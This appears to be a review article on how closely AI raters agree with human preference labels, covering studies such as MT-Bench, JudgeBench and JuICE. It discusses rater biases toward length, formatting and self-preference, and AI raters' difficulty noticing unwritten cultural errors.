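The best-known claim that AI raters match people comes from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023). MT-Bench has 80 questions, each with a follow-up, in eight categories, including writing, roleplay, coding and the humanities. Six models answered the questions, and 58 people, mostly graduate students, compared pairs of answers. GPT-4 compared the same pairs twice, with the order of the answers swapped. An answer won only if GPT-4 preferred it both times, and inconsistent verdicts counted as ties.

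On the first question of each conversation, GPT-4 agreed with individual people 85 per cent of the time, while people agreed with each other 81 per cent of the time. These figures exclude comparisons in which either rater declared a tie, about a third of the total. With ties included, agreement was 66 per cent for GPT-4 and 63 per cent among people, compared with 33 per cent for random choice. On the follow-up questions, it was 66 per cent for GPT-4 and 67 per cent among people. GPT-4 therefore agreed with people about as often as they agreed with each other, whether or not ties were counted. Because the researchers compared GPT-4 with individuals, majority voting did not raise its agreement rate.

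The researchers also compared GPT-4's judgments with votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users put their own questions to two anonymous models and pick the better answer. GPT-4 agreed with the votes 87 per cent of the time when ties were excluded and 64 per cent when they were included, similar to the results on MT-Bench.

Much of this agreement came from easy comparisons. The six models ranged from GPT-4 to LLaMA-13B, which had no training as an assistant. GPT-4 agreed with people about 70 per cent of the time when the two models being compared were of similar quality, and agreement rose to nearly 100 per cent as the gap in quality widened. Preference labels for training often compare two answers from the same model, so those comparisons tend to be difficult. When people who disagreed with GPT-4 saw its reasoning, they found it reasonable in 75 per cent of cases and were willing to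 change their choice in 34 per cent. Some of the disagreements were probably close calls, although a fluent explanation can also persuade people who were right.

### Recent results on summaries

Current models can agree with people overall about which summaries are better. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026), five models wrote summaries for five datasets, then rated each other's summaries alongside ones written by people. The human-written summaries beat every model's, with win rates between 70 and 95 per cent. Human evaluators had also found the models' summaries polished but less informative. The AI raters' agreement is notable because they were judging against their own work.

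The agreement was strongest on content, where every AI rater considered the human summaries more informative and more faithful to the source. On coherence and conciseness, the AI raters saw a smaller advantage for the human summaries, and some models' summaries scored as high or slightly higher. AI raters can get the overall ranking right while mislabelling many individual pairs, so this result is weaker evidence about preference labels than an agreement rate would be.

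*Rating Roulette* (2025) found a similar split when it measured agreement on individual summaries in SummEval, a set of news summaries that both experts and crowdworkers had rated. On whether a summary was consistent with the article, the best AI rater reached an alpha of 0.726 with the experts, who reached 0.798 among themselves. On fluency, the experts' alpha was 0.588, but the AI raters' agreement with them was low or negative. The experts agreed less on relevance, with an alpha of 0.398. Crowdworkers matched the experts much less closely than the best AI rater did, with an alpha of at most 0.247 on any criterion.

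When the criteria are narrow, AI raters can match an expert's labels better than human annotators do. *Incremental Summarization for Customer Support via Progressive Note-Taking and Agent Feedback* (2025) used GPT-4o to check whether summaries of 522 support cases covered the customer's issue, recorded what the support agent had promised and stayed true to the conversation. Human annotators answered the same questions three times, and the researchers took the majority answer. GPT-4o matched an expert auditor's labels better than the human majority did on almost every measure.

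### Recent results on helpfulness and instruction following

In most recent studies of general helpfulness, AI raters agree with people about as often as people agree with each other, but many of these studies are small. *TaP* (2025), which describes a method for generating preference data, compared raters on 300 pairs of responses and allowed ties. People agreed with each other almost 80 per cent of the time. Agreement between people and AI raters was mostly close to that and reached at most 90.3 per cent. The AI raters agreed with one another more than 90 per cent of the time.

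Other studies report similar results from fewer examples. In *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (2026), GPT-5 nano judged the helpfulness of answers in two subject areas, with 60 items and three human annotators in each. Its agreement with the annotators fell within the range of their agreement with one another. In *SHARD* (2026), which tests a method for making models both safe and helpful, Gemma 4 31B matched the majority of three crowdworkers on 76 per cent of helpfulness comparisons. The crowdworkers agreed moderately with one another (kappa 0.48). The comparisons covered only 50 prompts, so the 76 per cent figure has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points.

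AI labels still match human labels better than chance when the two answers are similar in length, so a shared preference for longer answers doesn't explain all of the agreement. *AISE-Bench* (2026) tested this with 173 pairs of answers to open-ended academic questions. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.77 for matching people's preferences, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.73 and Qwen3 scored 0.72. The comparison didn't include a score for how well people agree with one another, so it can't show whether the models match human labels as well as another person would.

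An AI rater can look better than it is when people seldom agree with each other. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), an AI rater matched the majority of human participants 72.0 per cent of the time, while pairs of people agreed only 56.0 per cent of the time, barely above chance for two options (alpha was 0.118). The AI rater was good at predicting the more popular answer, but the participants had few preferences in common.

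For general instruction following, the evidence is thinner. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) took 100 instructions from AlpacaEval, a collection of typical requests to an assistant, and had two Llama 3.1 models of different sizes answer them. The combined verdict of three AI raters matched the human choice of the more helpful answer 74 per cent of the time, a kappa of about 0.43. Again, there was no measure of how often people agreed with each other. The larger model won 66 per cent of comparisons according to the AI raters and 63 per cent according to people. These totals are close even though the AI and human labels differed on about a quarter of the comparisons, because disagreements in opposite directions mostly cancelled out.

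*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) reports an earlier check that also measured how closely human raters agreed with one another. GPT-4o mini rated responses from models that researchers had altered internally to make them write about a chosen concept. It scored how strongly the concept appeared, how well the response fitted the instruction and how fluent it was. Its scores correlated with human ratings at 0.58, and the human ratings correlated with one another at 0.57. Only five people took part, each scoring 30 responses.

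The evidence of agreement is stronger when researchers break instructions into explicit requirements. In *PRBench* (2025), experts and AI raters checked whether answers to 101 professional tasks met each criterion on a list. Kappa was 0.589 between two experts, about 0.60 between the experts and either GPT-4.1 or o4-mini, and 0.535 between the experts and Claude Haiku 4.5. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), raters judged whether responses broke a stated rule about undesirable behaviour. The AI rater agreed with people 86.7 per cent of the time (kappa 0.71), and people agreed with each other 88.9 per cent of the time (kappa 0.76). In both studies, people had already decided what counted as a good answer, so the AI rater only had to check responses against their criteria.

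Even with a clear criterion, an AI rater can agree with human labels at a high rate by always giving the most common label. In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026), the rater called the descriptions in all 105 responses accurate, so it agreed with the researchers on 102 but missed all three errors.

### What high-agreement tasks have in common

AI raters agree with people most when the prompt contains everything needed for the decision, such as the original text of a summary or a reference answer to a question. In *AMA-Bench* (2026), a test of AI systems' memory, the AI rater had a reference answer for each question and matched human verdicts 92.7 per cent of the time. In *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol sorted factual answers into three grades and agreed with human annotators on 90 to 93 per cent of them, with kappas between 0.82 and 0.88. These agreement rates are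 well above those for general helpfulness, where the rater also has to decide what makes an answer good.

AI labels also match human labels more closely when the answer depends on something visible in the text rather than a matter of degree. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026) studied what assistants do when a user objects to an answer. An AI rater and a human expert agreed 97 per cent of the time on whether the assistant apologised, but only 71 per cent of the time on whether it had kept, softened, dropped or replaced its original claim. Two human experts agreed at similar rates, 97 and 69 per cent. Most of the disagreement was about how far the assistant had retreated, and both pairs of raters agreed more often when they only had to separate claims the assistant broadly kept from those it gave up.

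Large differences in quality make agreement easier too, as the MT-Bench results show. Relative judgements can also be sound when a rater's absolute scores are wrong. In *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (2026), two people and three AI raters scored 73 claims from 1 to 5. GPT-5 gave the same score as the first person 56 per cent of the time, and the second person did so 58 per cent of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro matched the first person 27 per cent of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so 19 per cent of the time, because both scored too generously. All three AI raters still ranked the systems that produced the claims in the same order as the first person.

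The AI rater also has to be familiar with the standard. On everyday moral questions, several models in *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) matched the human majority more than 90 per cent of the time, though they did worse on questions of justice. Agreement can fall sharply when an unusual consideration is added. *LLMAdBench* (2026) asked people to compare chatbot responses that contained advertising. The best AI raters predicted the human choice (one response, the other or a tie) only 48 to 50 per cent of the time. A majority vote of eight models did no better, because several tended to make the same choices. A much smaller model, Qwen3-8B, did better after training on human preferences for this task.

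Many of the human raters in these studies had similar backgrounds. Anthropic recruited its crowdworkers in the United States, and *SHARD* accepted only people from the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and New Zealand. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) compared 54 AI raters with North American annotators on 1,994 items, and the researchers warn that the annotators' judgements may reflect their cultural and linguistic perspectives.

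## Tasks on which agreement drops: hard facts, expert work and taste

AI raters agree with people less often when checking difficult answers, assessing specialist work or choosing between two competent pieces of writing. The reasons differ by task. A more capable model finds more of the mistakes in a proof, but its choices between pieces of writing don't necessarily match an editor's.

### Answers that are hard to check

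Crowdworkers who are short of time may not be able to tell which of two conflicting solutions to a maths problem, if either, is right, so their preference labels are a poor standard for such pairs. *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) compared AI raters with known answers instead. The researchers took questions from college-level exams, logic puzzles, maths competitions and programming contests, and had GPT-4o answer each one several times. When some of its answers were right and others wrong, they paired one of each, which produced 350 pairs. Both answers in a pair came from the same model, so their style gave raters little indication of which was right.

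Each AI rater judged every pair in both orders, and contradictory verdicts counted as an error. GPT-4o picked the correct answer for 50.9 per cent of pairs with a simple prompt and 56.6 per cent with a prompt that told it to write its own answer first. Tan and colleagues call the lower figure no better than random guessing. That is true if the rater picks one answer at random and keeps it when the order is reversed, but a rater that guessed afresh each time would get both orders right for only 25 per cent of pairs. GPT-4o therefore probably did a little better than the comparison suggests.

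Models were about as good at judging answers as at producing them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 64.6 per cent of the problems and judged 64.3 per cent of the pairs correctly. GPT-4o solved 54.6 per cent of the problems, but how its judging compared with its solving varied by subject. In maths it judged 75.0 per cent of pairs correctly and solved 58.9 per cent of problems, while in programming it judged 59.5 per cent correctly and solved 73.8 per cent.

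Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy fell to 44.8 per cent on a second set of pairs, which the researchers built from its own inconsistent answers. This matters when a model provides the feedback for its own training, because it has most trouble rating answers to the questions it answers unreliably.

The best models have since overcome most of this difficulty. In the original study, o3-mini, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before answering, already reached 80.9 per cent. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) on 154 JudgeBench pairs. Kimi-K3 was right on 93.5 per cent of them, and Qwen3.6-27B, a much smaller model, on 90.9 per cent. Other recent models still struggled. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 71.4 per cent and Llama 4 Maverick 66.9 per cent.

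In the same study, this ability helped little in predicting what people like. On Arena-Expert, a set of human votes from the website formerly called Chatbot Arena, Kimi-K3 matched the human choice only 59.0 per cent of the time. Mistral Small 24B, which scored 61.7 per cent on JudgeBench, matched it 55.7 per cent of the time. The gap between the two models was 32 points in finding the correct answer but only about three points in matching human votes. Gemma 4 31B had the best result on Arena-Expert, at 66.4 per cent.

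### Research plans judged by experts

Expert work often can't be checked against a known answer, and evaluating it properly can take months. Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, trained a language model to write research plans and then asked 25 machine-learning experts whether the plans had improved. For each of 100 research goals, three experts compared a plan from the trained model with one from the same model before training, with 45 minutes set aside for each comparison. The experts also checked each plan against a list of requirements for its goal. Three AI raters made the same comparisons and checks.

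| AI rater | Chose the same plan as the expert majority | Kappa | Confirmed requirements that experts marked as violated | Confirmed requirements that experts marked as satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Thinking | 75.3% | 0.44 | 95–98% | 22–29% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.9% | 0.27 | 89–91% | 46–49% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 50.0% | 0.08 | 96–98% | 31–34% |

The agreement rates for choosing a plan have margins of error of 9 to 11 percentage points, so GPT-5-Thinking and Gemini 2.5 Pro are too close to rank. Claude 4 Sonnet was clearly worse than both. The experts preferred the trained model's plan in 70 per cent of their individual judgements, so a rater that always chose that plan would match them about that often. This is why Gemini's 73.9 per cent agreement comes with such a low kappa. The majority vote of the three AI raters matched the experts 69.2 per cent of the time, so combining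 the raters didn't help.

The last two columns of the table, which cover the plans from before and after training, show that the AI raters were much stricter than the experts. The AI raters nearly always agreed when the experts found a violation, but a rater that rejected everything would too. For the trained model's plans, the published rates imply that GPT-5-Thinking marked about 75 of every 100 requirements as violated, while the expert majority marked about 16. Most of GPT-5-Thinking's objections were therefore to parts of the plans that the experts had accepted.

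The AI raters and the experts applied different standards. The AI raters passed a requirement only if the relevant part of the plan broke none of seven general guidelines, on matters such as specific detail, good justification and reasonable cost. The experts, whom Goel and colleagues describe as generally lenient, tended to pass a requirement if the plan addressed it, even imperfectly. Nobody carried out the plans, so the study cannot show whether the AI raters found real flaws that the experts overlooked or complained about details that didn't matter.

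GPT-5-Thinking agreed with the experts least often on individual requirements and most often on which plan was better. Its strictness evidently did little harm to its comparisons, but its scores would mislead a developer who used them to decide whether a plan was good enough to carry out.

Agreement also depended on what the raters were comparing. The three AI raters matched the expert majority 78 to 84 per cent of the time on which plan better addressed the stated requirements, but 50 to 66 per cent of the time on which plan was clearer to execute. A list of criteria, like the one that worked well in *PRBench*, helps only as far as raters agree on what meets each criterion.

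### Creative writing

*Beyond Correctness* (2025) tested AI raters on pairs of texts such as stories, poems and scripts. The texts in each pair were similar in length and had no factual or grammatical errors, so the raters had to choose on the quality of the writing. Fourteen language models matched the human preference 53.9 per cent of the time on average, where guessing would give 50 per cent. Models that reason before answering did no better than the others. Reward models did better than these general-purpose models.

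Results varied widely by genre. OpenAI's o3 matched the human preference on 72.0 per cent of poetry pairs but only 21.7 per cent of scriptwriting pairs. Guessing would rarely score that low, even on a couple of dozen pairs, so o3 probably favoured something in the scripts that the human evaluators disliked.

*Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026), which reuses 263 of these pairs, describes how they were labeled. Eleven professional evaluators trained for eight hours on a common rubric, then scored the texts from 0 to 3 for creativity, style and emotional resonance. The dataset includes a pair only if at least two of three evaluators preferred the same text and the scores differed by at least one point. Three people choosing between two texts always produce a majority unless someone declares a tie, so the two-out-of-three rule is a weak filter, and a fourth professional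 might disagree with many of the labels.

*LitBench* (2025) reached a more favourable conclusion. The strongest general-purpose models came close to models trained specifically to judge creative writing, and the paper describes them as a workable substitute when human labels are unavailable. It measured human preference by the upvotes that stories received on Reddit. Upvotes combine the tastes of many readers, and a popular choice is easier to predict than the choice of a few professionals. Upvotes also depend on things other than quality, which the paper lists as a limitation.

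*Creativity Benchmark* (2025) compared how AI raters and human panels ranked models by the creativity of their marketing ideas. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, was typically 0.35 or lower. Replacing one AI rater with another often changed the order of the models. The study advises against using AI raters to choose a model for this work.

### The same qualities with different priorities

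Two raters can see the same qualities in a pair of responses and still prefer different ones. Cao and colleagues asked 21 AI raters to pick the better response in each pair and to compare the two on 87 qualities, such as clarity, correctness and level of detail. For one pair, about exercising at home, 19 raters split 8 to 11 over which response was better. All 19 considered the second response more specific, and all 18 whose verdicts on insight didn't change with the display order considered the first more insightful.

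After the researchers excluded two models with severe position bias, any two AI raters that chose different winners still agreed on individual qualities in 85.9 per cent of comparisons. Seven people who judged 21 selected pairs also agreed more often on individual qualities (92.8 per cent) than on the winner (57.6 per cent). Correctness was an exception. AI raters that chose different winners agreed on which response was more factually accurate only 64.2 per cent of the time.

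Cao and colleagues then tested whether they could reduce disagreement by changing only the priorities. They kept each AI rater's verdicts on the 87 qualities, learned new weights for those qualities from part of a dataset's labels, and tested the new weights on the rest. Average agreement with MT-Bench's human labels rose from 62.1 to 78.5 per cent. On JudgeBench, average agreement fell from 73.2 to 70.9 per cent, and Kimi-K3's agreement fell from 93.5 to 80.5 per cent.

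New weights can correct a rater that favors detail more than its users do, but they can't reveal an error the rater has missed. They may also fit quirks of a dataset. MT-Bench covers few questions and models, so part of the gain there may come from recurring features of those models' answers. On Arena-Expert, new weights raised agreement by less than one point, perhaps because the voters didn't share a common set of priorities.

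### When people disagree with each other

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined why people choose different responses, using MultiPref and HelpSteer2, two datasets with several human labels for each pair. Excluding ties and slight preferences, raters disagreed about which response was better for 39 per cent of pairs in MultiPref and 24 per cent in HelpSteer2.

The researchers read 100 of the disputed pairs from each dataset and recorded the likely causes, often more than one per pair. Length was the most common, contributing to 38 per cent of disputes in MultiPref and 44 per cent in HelpSteer2. Formatting contributed to 20 and 32 per cent respectively, and ambiguous prompts to 20 and 22 per cent. Personal taste contributed to 14 and 22 per cent, for instance when a user asked for a bean recipe in the style of "Jabberwocky". Errors in a response contributed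 to only 14 and 24 per cent.

These percentages are approximate, since three of the researchers agreed only moderately about the causes when they checked a further sample (kappa just under 0.6). Still, most disputes had a reasonable explanation other than someone making a mistake. If two people want answers of different lengths, an AI rater can't agree with both, and disagreeing with one of them isn't an error the way choosing a wrong proof is.

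An AI rater could declare a tie in such cases, but the one that Zhang and colleagues tested usually named a winner. On MultiPref, it did so for 73.1 per cent of the pairs on which people agreed and 73.8 per cent of those on which they disagreed. On HelpSteer2, it was somewhat more cautious when people disagreed, naming a winner for 57.3 per cent of those pairs, compared with 64.6 per cent of the pairs on which they agreed. But the figure rose to 65.0 per cent for the HelpSteer2 pairs on which people disagreed most strongly. A developer therefore can't rely on the rater's ties to find the pairs that need a closer look.

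The AI rater also favoured certain kinds of response in disputed pairs. When one response did what the user asked and the other refused, it chose the compliant response 68 per cent of the time and the refusal 18 per cent of the time. When both refused, it preferred refusals that suggested a solution or professional help to those that only said the model couldn't comply. For ambiguous requests, it gave answers covering several interpretations an average of 8.48 out of 10, compared with 6.94 for answers that asked the user to clarify, although asking can be the better response.

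Some of the disagreement between people can be predicted from who is judging, so it is not all carelessness. He, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *PERSONAJUDGE*, collected 4,200 judgements from 32 trained annotators and asked language models to predict what a particular person would choose. Showing a model a few of that person's earlier judgements and the reasons for them raised accuracy by up to 9.9 percentage points compared with showing no examples. Records of how people had clicked through the task often made predictions worse. Bannihatti Kumar, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Curiosity-Driven LLM-as-a-judge for Personalized Creative Judgment*, also improved predictions of individual experts' opinions of short stories.

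### Length, formatting and self-preference

AI raters also tend to favour long, heavily formatted responses across many kinds of task, even when a shorter one is more accurate. Cao and colleagues measured this with pairs from RM-Bench in which the correct response was plain and the wrong one was more elaborate and formatted. Their 21 AI raters chose the correct response 65.1 per cent of the time on average, but Mistral Small 24B did so only 29.7 per cent of the time.

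Newer models are much less swayed by formatting. Gemma 3 27B chose the plain, correct response 46.9 per cent of the time, and its successor, Gemma 4 31B, chose it 81.5 per cent of the time. Kimi-K3 and Muse Glimmer 30B shared the highest score, 83.6 per cent. Some of the remaining mistakes may not be due to formatting, since a rater can also miss an error in an answer.

A bias towards length becomes more serious when a model can earn a higher score by writing more. In early experiments, Goel and colleagues saw their model's research plans grow much longer during training. They attributed this partly to AI raters' preference for length and partly to the checklist, since a longer plan is likely to cover more items. They then penalised any plan longer than 750 words.

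Self-preference, the tendency to favour text that resembles the rater's own, is harder to measure because a model's own text may be better. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) addressed this by having people and an AI rater score the same stories on 11 aspects of creativity, without telling them which stories people had written. The human evaluators found little difference between human and AI stories, scoring the AI stories significantly higher only on authenticity and elaboration. The AI rater strongly favoured the AI stories, and its scores differed significantly from the human scores on all 11 aspects.

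The study calls this self-preference, but a general preference for AI-generated text could produce much the same result. AI raters can also favour another company's model. In *Creativity Benchmark*, Gemini 2.0 Flash gave Llama 3 405B comparatively high ratings, and several raters often preferred OpenAI's o3. Using a rater from a different company than the rated model therefore reduces the risk of self-preference but doesn't guarantee a neutral judgement.

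### Comparable faults in human labels

Human raters have some of the same weaknesses. Tan and colleagues argue that people judging difficult answers may choose the one that sounds more plausible or is longer, though they didn't measure how often this happens. A confident tone, or agreement with the user's stated opinion, could mislead a hurried rater in the same way. Length does influence people, as it did the evaluators who compared summaries for Lee and colleagues.

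People also overlook errors. In the disputes that Zhang and colleagues traced to a mistake in one response, some raters had probably missed the mistake, while others may have noticed it and considered it minor. If most human raters miss an error and the AI rater catches it, the AI rater's label counts as wrong in the agreement rate.

Some faults in preference labels come from the way researchers collect them. He et al. let annotators answer "neutral", and some people chose it far more often than others. This habit was fairly stable: how often people chose "neutral" when judging helpfulness correlated at 0.73 with how often they chose it when judging harmlessness. Many preference datasets offer only two choices, so a person with no preference has to pick one anyway. An AI rater's agreement score then drops if it doesn't match a choice that the person might not make again.

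## Cultural errors that AI raters miss

Some faults in a response are visible only to readers who know the place it describes. One AI-written story set in Bangladesh put its character in a coffee shop, but a local reader would expect a roadside tea stall. Another, set in Indonesia, used jasmine as a pleasant city smell, although Indonesian readers associate the scent with funerals and ceremonies. A fact-checker would pass both stories, because Bangladesh has coffee shops and jasmine grows in Indonesia.

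### Checkable mistakes and thick errors

Both examples come from *JuICE* (2026), a study by researchers at KAIST in South Korea, Google and Universitas Gadjah Mada in Indonesia of whether AI raters notice such faults. A checkable cultural mistake contradicts something a person can look up, such as whether a university offers a degree in environmental science. A thick cultural error reads as wrong to a local even though it contradicts no such fact. The term goes back to the anthropologist Clifford Geertz, whose "thick description" of a custom includes what it means to the people who practise it.

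Thick cultural errors take several forms. A response can combine real things that don't belong together, such as suggesting a pizza cone filled with capcay, a saucy Chinese-Indonesian vegetable dish, as a snack for walking around an amusement park. It can misjudge what a custom includes, as when an Indonesian text equated "religious activities" with Islamic study, although Indonesia recognises six religions. It can also get a connotation wrong, as with the jasmine, or leave out something local readers would expect. The study also counts failures of tone and register as thick errors of language.

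The boundary between checkable and thick errors isn't sharp. One error counted as thick is a list of Indonesia's minority religions that leaves out Catholicism and Confucianism, though anyone could check it against the official list. The researchers had Gemini 3.1 Pro sort most of the errors into categories. On a sample of 191, its agreement with human labels was moderate (kappa 0.56), as was agreement between people (0.59), so the study's totals for thick and checkable errors are approximate.

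### How people and AI models marked the errors

The responses answered everyday requests for stories, creative ideas and practical advice, set in the United States, South Korea, Indonesia or Bangladesh. Three language models wrote them in English for all four countries, and also in Korean, Indonesian and Bengali for the last three. This gave seven combinations of country and language with 150 responses each, or 1,050 in total. Another model then corrected the grammar so that simple mistakes wouldn't dominate the results.

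The researchers recruited 44 native speakers, 14 from Bangladesh and 10 from each of the other countries, who had all spent at least half their lives in their own country. Two of them read each response, marked any words that seemed culturally or linguistically wrong and explained why. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 did the same task separately.

In a second stage, people checked every marked error. If one of a response's two annotators had found the error, the other checked it, and if a model had found it, both did. An error stayed in the dataset only if everyone who checked it agreed, which left 7,470 errors.

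Thick errors made up 46.5 per cent of the errors people found, 39.1 per cent of Gemini's and 24.0 per cent of GPT-5.1's. The models marked more errors overall, so a lower share doesn't always mean fewer thick errors. In the first stage, people marked an average of 2.3 errors per response, GPT-5.1 about 3.3 and Gemini about 4.9. Multiplying these averages by the shares gives roughly 1.9 thick errors per response for Gemini, 1.1 for people and 0.8 for GPT-5.1. Gemini evidently could find thick errors, though not necessarily the ones local readers noticed.

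People also overlooked many errors. Depending on the country and language, annotators accepted 84 to 93 per cent of the errors that the two models had marked, but only 64 to 87 per cent of those that another person had marked. The models' explanations may have persuaded some annotators, and simple language errors are easier to agree on than a misplaced connotation. People agreed least about American responses, where thick errors made up the largest share of the errors they found (69.7 per cent). Even people from the same country often disagree about whether something is a thick error.

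### How many errors the AI raters caught

The researchers then tested other models as AI raters by comparing the words each one marked with the validated errors. Precision is the share of a rater's marks that match a validated error, and recall is the share of validated errors that the rater marked. The F1 score combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An F1 of 1 means the rater marked every error and nothing else. The score is low if either precision or recall is low, so a rater can't do well by marking everything or by marking only the most obvious errors.

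The best rater, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had an F1 of 0.51. Of its marks, 46 per cent matched validated errors (precision), and it found 55 per cent of the validated errors (recall). GPT-5.5 was close behind with an F1 of 0.50. Claude Opus 4.7 was more cautious, with a higher precision of 0.55 but a recall of only 0.36, for an F1 of 0.44.

The full set of errors favours raters that resemble Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, because those two models found many of the errors in it. Counting only the errors that people found gives a better test of whether AI raters notice what local readers notice. Gemini 3 Flash caught 48 per cent of these, the highest share of any model, and Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 46 per cent.

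Recall also varied by type of error. The table gives the range for the six raters with the highest F1 scores, measured on the full set.

| Type of error | Example | Share of errors caught |
|---|---|---|
| Plain language mistake | Using the Indonesian word for soybeans to mean soy milk | 36–72% |
| Checkable cultural mistake | A degree course that the named university doesn't offer | 38–69% |
| Wrong boundary of a custom | Treating all religious activity in Indonesia as Islamic | 28–47% |
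| Wrong connotation | Jasmine as a sign of peace | 25–55% |
| Missing cultural context | A fan in a Seoul sports bar holding a soda, where beer is the custom | 19–31% |

AI raters therefore missed many checkable mistakes as well as thick errors. Across all 14 models in a wider comparison, recall was lower for thick errors than for checkable mistakes in each of the seven combinations of country and language, but only by 3 to 10 percentage points. The gap was smaller among the weaker models, which missed many errors of both kinds.

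Some apparent misses may come from how the researchers matched marks to validated errors. A mark counted only if the words it shared with a validated error made up more than a fifth of all the words in the two, so a rater that detected the right problem but marked the wrong phrase could get no credit. To check this, the researchers also asked each rater whether a sentence contained an error. Gemini 3.1 Pro did slightly better on this task, with an F1 of 0.57, but the raters still had the most trouble with missing context.

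Agreement rates on the sentence task look much better than the F1 scores. Claude Opus 4.7 gave the right answer for 85 per cent of sentences but caught only 24 per cent of those with an error. The published rates imply that about 18 per cent of the sentences contained an error, so a rater that never reported one would have been right about 82 per cent of the time.

### What the consensus rule and the small pool leave out

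Keeping only unanimous errors understates the AI raters' precision, because a mark counts as a false alarm when one annotator considers the marked item wrong and the other accepts it. The rule also makes low recall harder to excuse, since everyone who checked the remaining errors agreed they were wrong.

There is no human figure to compare with the 48 per cent. A second local reader working alone might also have found only some of the errors that the first one marked. The result shows that AI raters and local readers notice different things, but not how much better another person would have done.

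The dataset also reflects who its annotators were. Each country had only 10 to 14, and two read each response. Many came from universities. Eight of the ten Korean annotators were under 25 and nine were women, while 13 of the 14 Bangladeshi annotators were men. Older Koreans might object to a description of a family ceremony that students would accept. The researchers warn that the dataset may overrepresent what younger and more educated speakers notice.

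*JuICE* tested single responses, so its figures don't apply directly to choices between two. Its instructions told the raters to look for cultural errors, which made the test easier in that respect than ordinary preference labelling. An AI rater asked only to pick the better response would probably notice fewer of these errors.

### Giving the rater a taxonomy and examples

One possible remedy is to tell AI raters what thick errors look like. *JuICE* tested this by giving Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight Google model, definitions and examples of each error type. The model's recall rose from 34.0 to 38.5 per cent, with gains of 6.8 percentage points for thick errors and 4.5 for checkable ones. But its precision fell from 59.8 to 52.1 per cent, so its F1 rose only from 0.431 to 0.441. F1 varied by more than that between versions of the prompt.

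When the examples contained only checkable mistakes and simple language errors, Gemma's recall fell in four of the five thick categories. Raters seem to look for the kinds of error they are shown, so a list of easy cases can lead them to miss subtle ones.

The guidance raised recall for thick cultural errors more in two stronger models. Averaged over its three versions, the gain was 12.2 percentage points for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 10.4 for Gemini 3 Flash. Both models also raised more false alarms, and their F1 scores fell slightly. This trade-off could suit a developer who has people check whatever the AI rater flags. It would be less useful where AI labels go straight into training, because the extra false alarms would go in too. The researchers add that a prompt can bring out cultural knowledge a model already has but can't supply what it never learned.

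### AI raters that can read the norm

AI raters do much better when someone has written down the relevant norm for them. To study how language models use cultural information, Arif, Danisman and colleagues (2026), in *The Culture Within*, turned descriptions of customs in 75 countries from the Cultural Atlas, an online reference work, into 9,261 short situations. In one, a guest at a birthday party in Indonesia hands the host a wrapped present. The documented norm is not to open gifts immediately, so the host should put it aside.

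Two AI raters, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.6 27B, judged whether models' advice on such situations was aligned, partially aligned or misaligned with the norm. Each rater saw the country, the norm, the situation and the response. Three people with the same information labelled 65 of these responses, giving 105 human labels. Gemma matched 85.7 per cent of the human labels on whether a response was aligned (kappa 0.72), and Qwen matched 86.7 per cent (kappa 0.73).

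When the AI raters disagreed with people, they were usually stricter. People called 59 per cent of the responses aligned, while each AI rater called about 49 per cent aligned, and neither rater approved a response that a person had called misaligned. The two raters agreed with each other on 94.4 per cent of all the responses in the study. Their judgements were closer to each other's than to people's, so a second AI rater would have caught few of the first one's mistakes.

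The human labels in this check measure something different from those in *JuICE*. Three people can't be local readers for 75 countries, but they didn't need to be because they were given the norm. Their agreement with the AI raters shows that both could apply a written norm to a response, but the check didn't require either to notice a fault that no document mentioned.

### Whether writing the norm down makes the difference

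The two studies suggest that AI raters can apply written norms but miss unwritten ones. Differences in model ability don't explain this, since Gemma 4 31B took part in both studies. It matched people on 86 per cent of labels when it had the norm, but found only 34 per cent of the validated errors when it had to search for them. However, the tasks were very different, since raters in one study judged a single named custom, while those in the other searched a response of up to 400 words for anything wrong. Neither study had the same rater judge the same responses with and without the norm.

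Another experiment by Arif and colleagues comes closer to that comparison. They gave three models, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 3.5 27B, a situation and two possible actions, only one of which fitted the norm. The task resembles pairwise preference labelling, although the models were choosing what to do, not rating another model's answer. They chose correctly 76 to 87 per cent of the time when the prompt gave only the country, and 93 to 98 per cent when it also stated the norm.

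A written norm therefore helps, but the models could already recognize many of these customs without one. The norms all came from a public reference work and the two actions contrasted clearly, so the experiment can't show how the models would handle an undocumented custom.

*XL-SafetyBench* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models notice local sensitivities in ten countries, and its results also partly fit the explanation. On average, the models recognised problems with local laws most often, in 56.3 per cent of cases, and symbolic taboos such as unlucky numbers and colours least often, in 31.5 per cent. The researchers suggest that laws appear in more documents and in more explicit terms. But the results also point to attention as a second cause. Ten leading models recognised the problem 83.2 per cent of the time when a short question centred on the sensitive act, such as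 throwing away bread in Türkiye, where people consider this disrespectful. When the same act was a passing detail in a longer request, recognition fell to 49.9 per cent.

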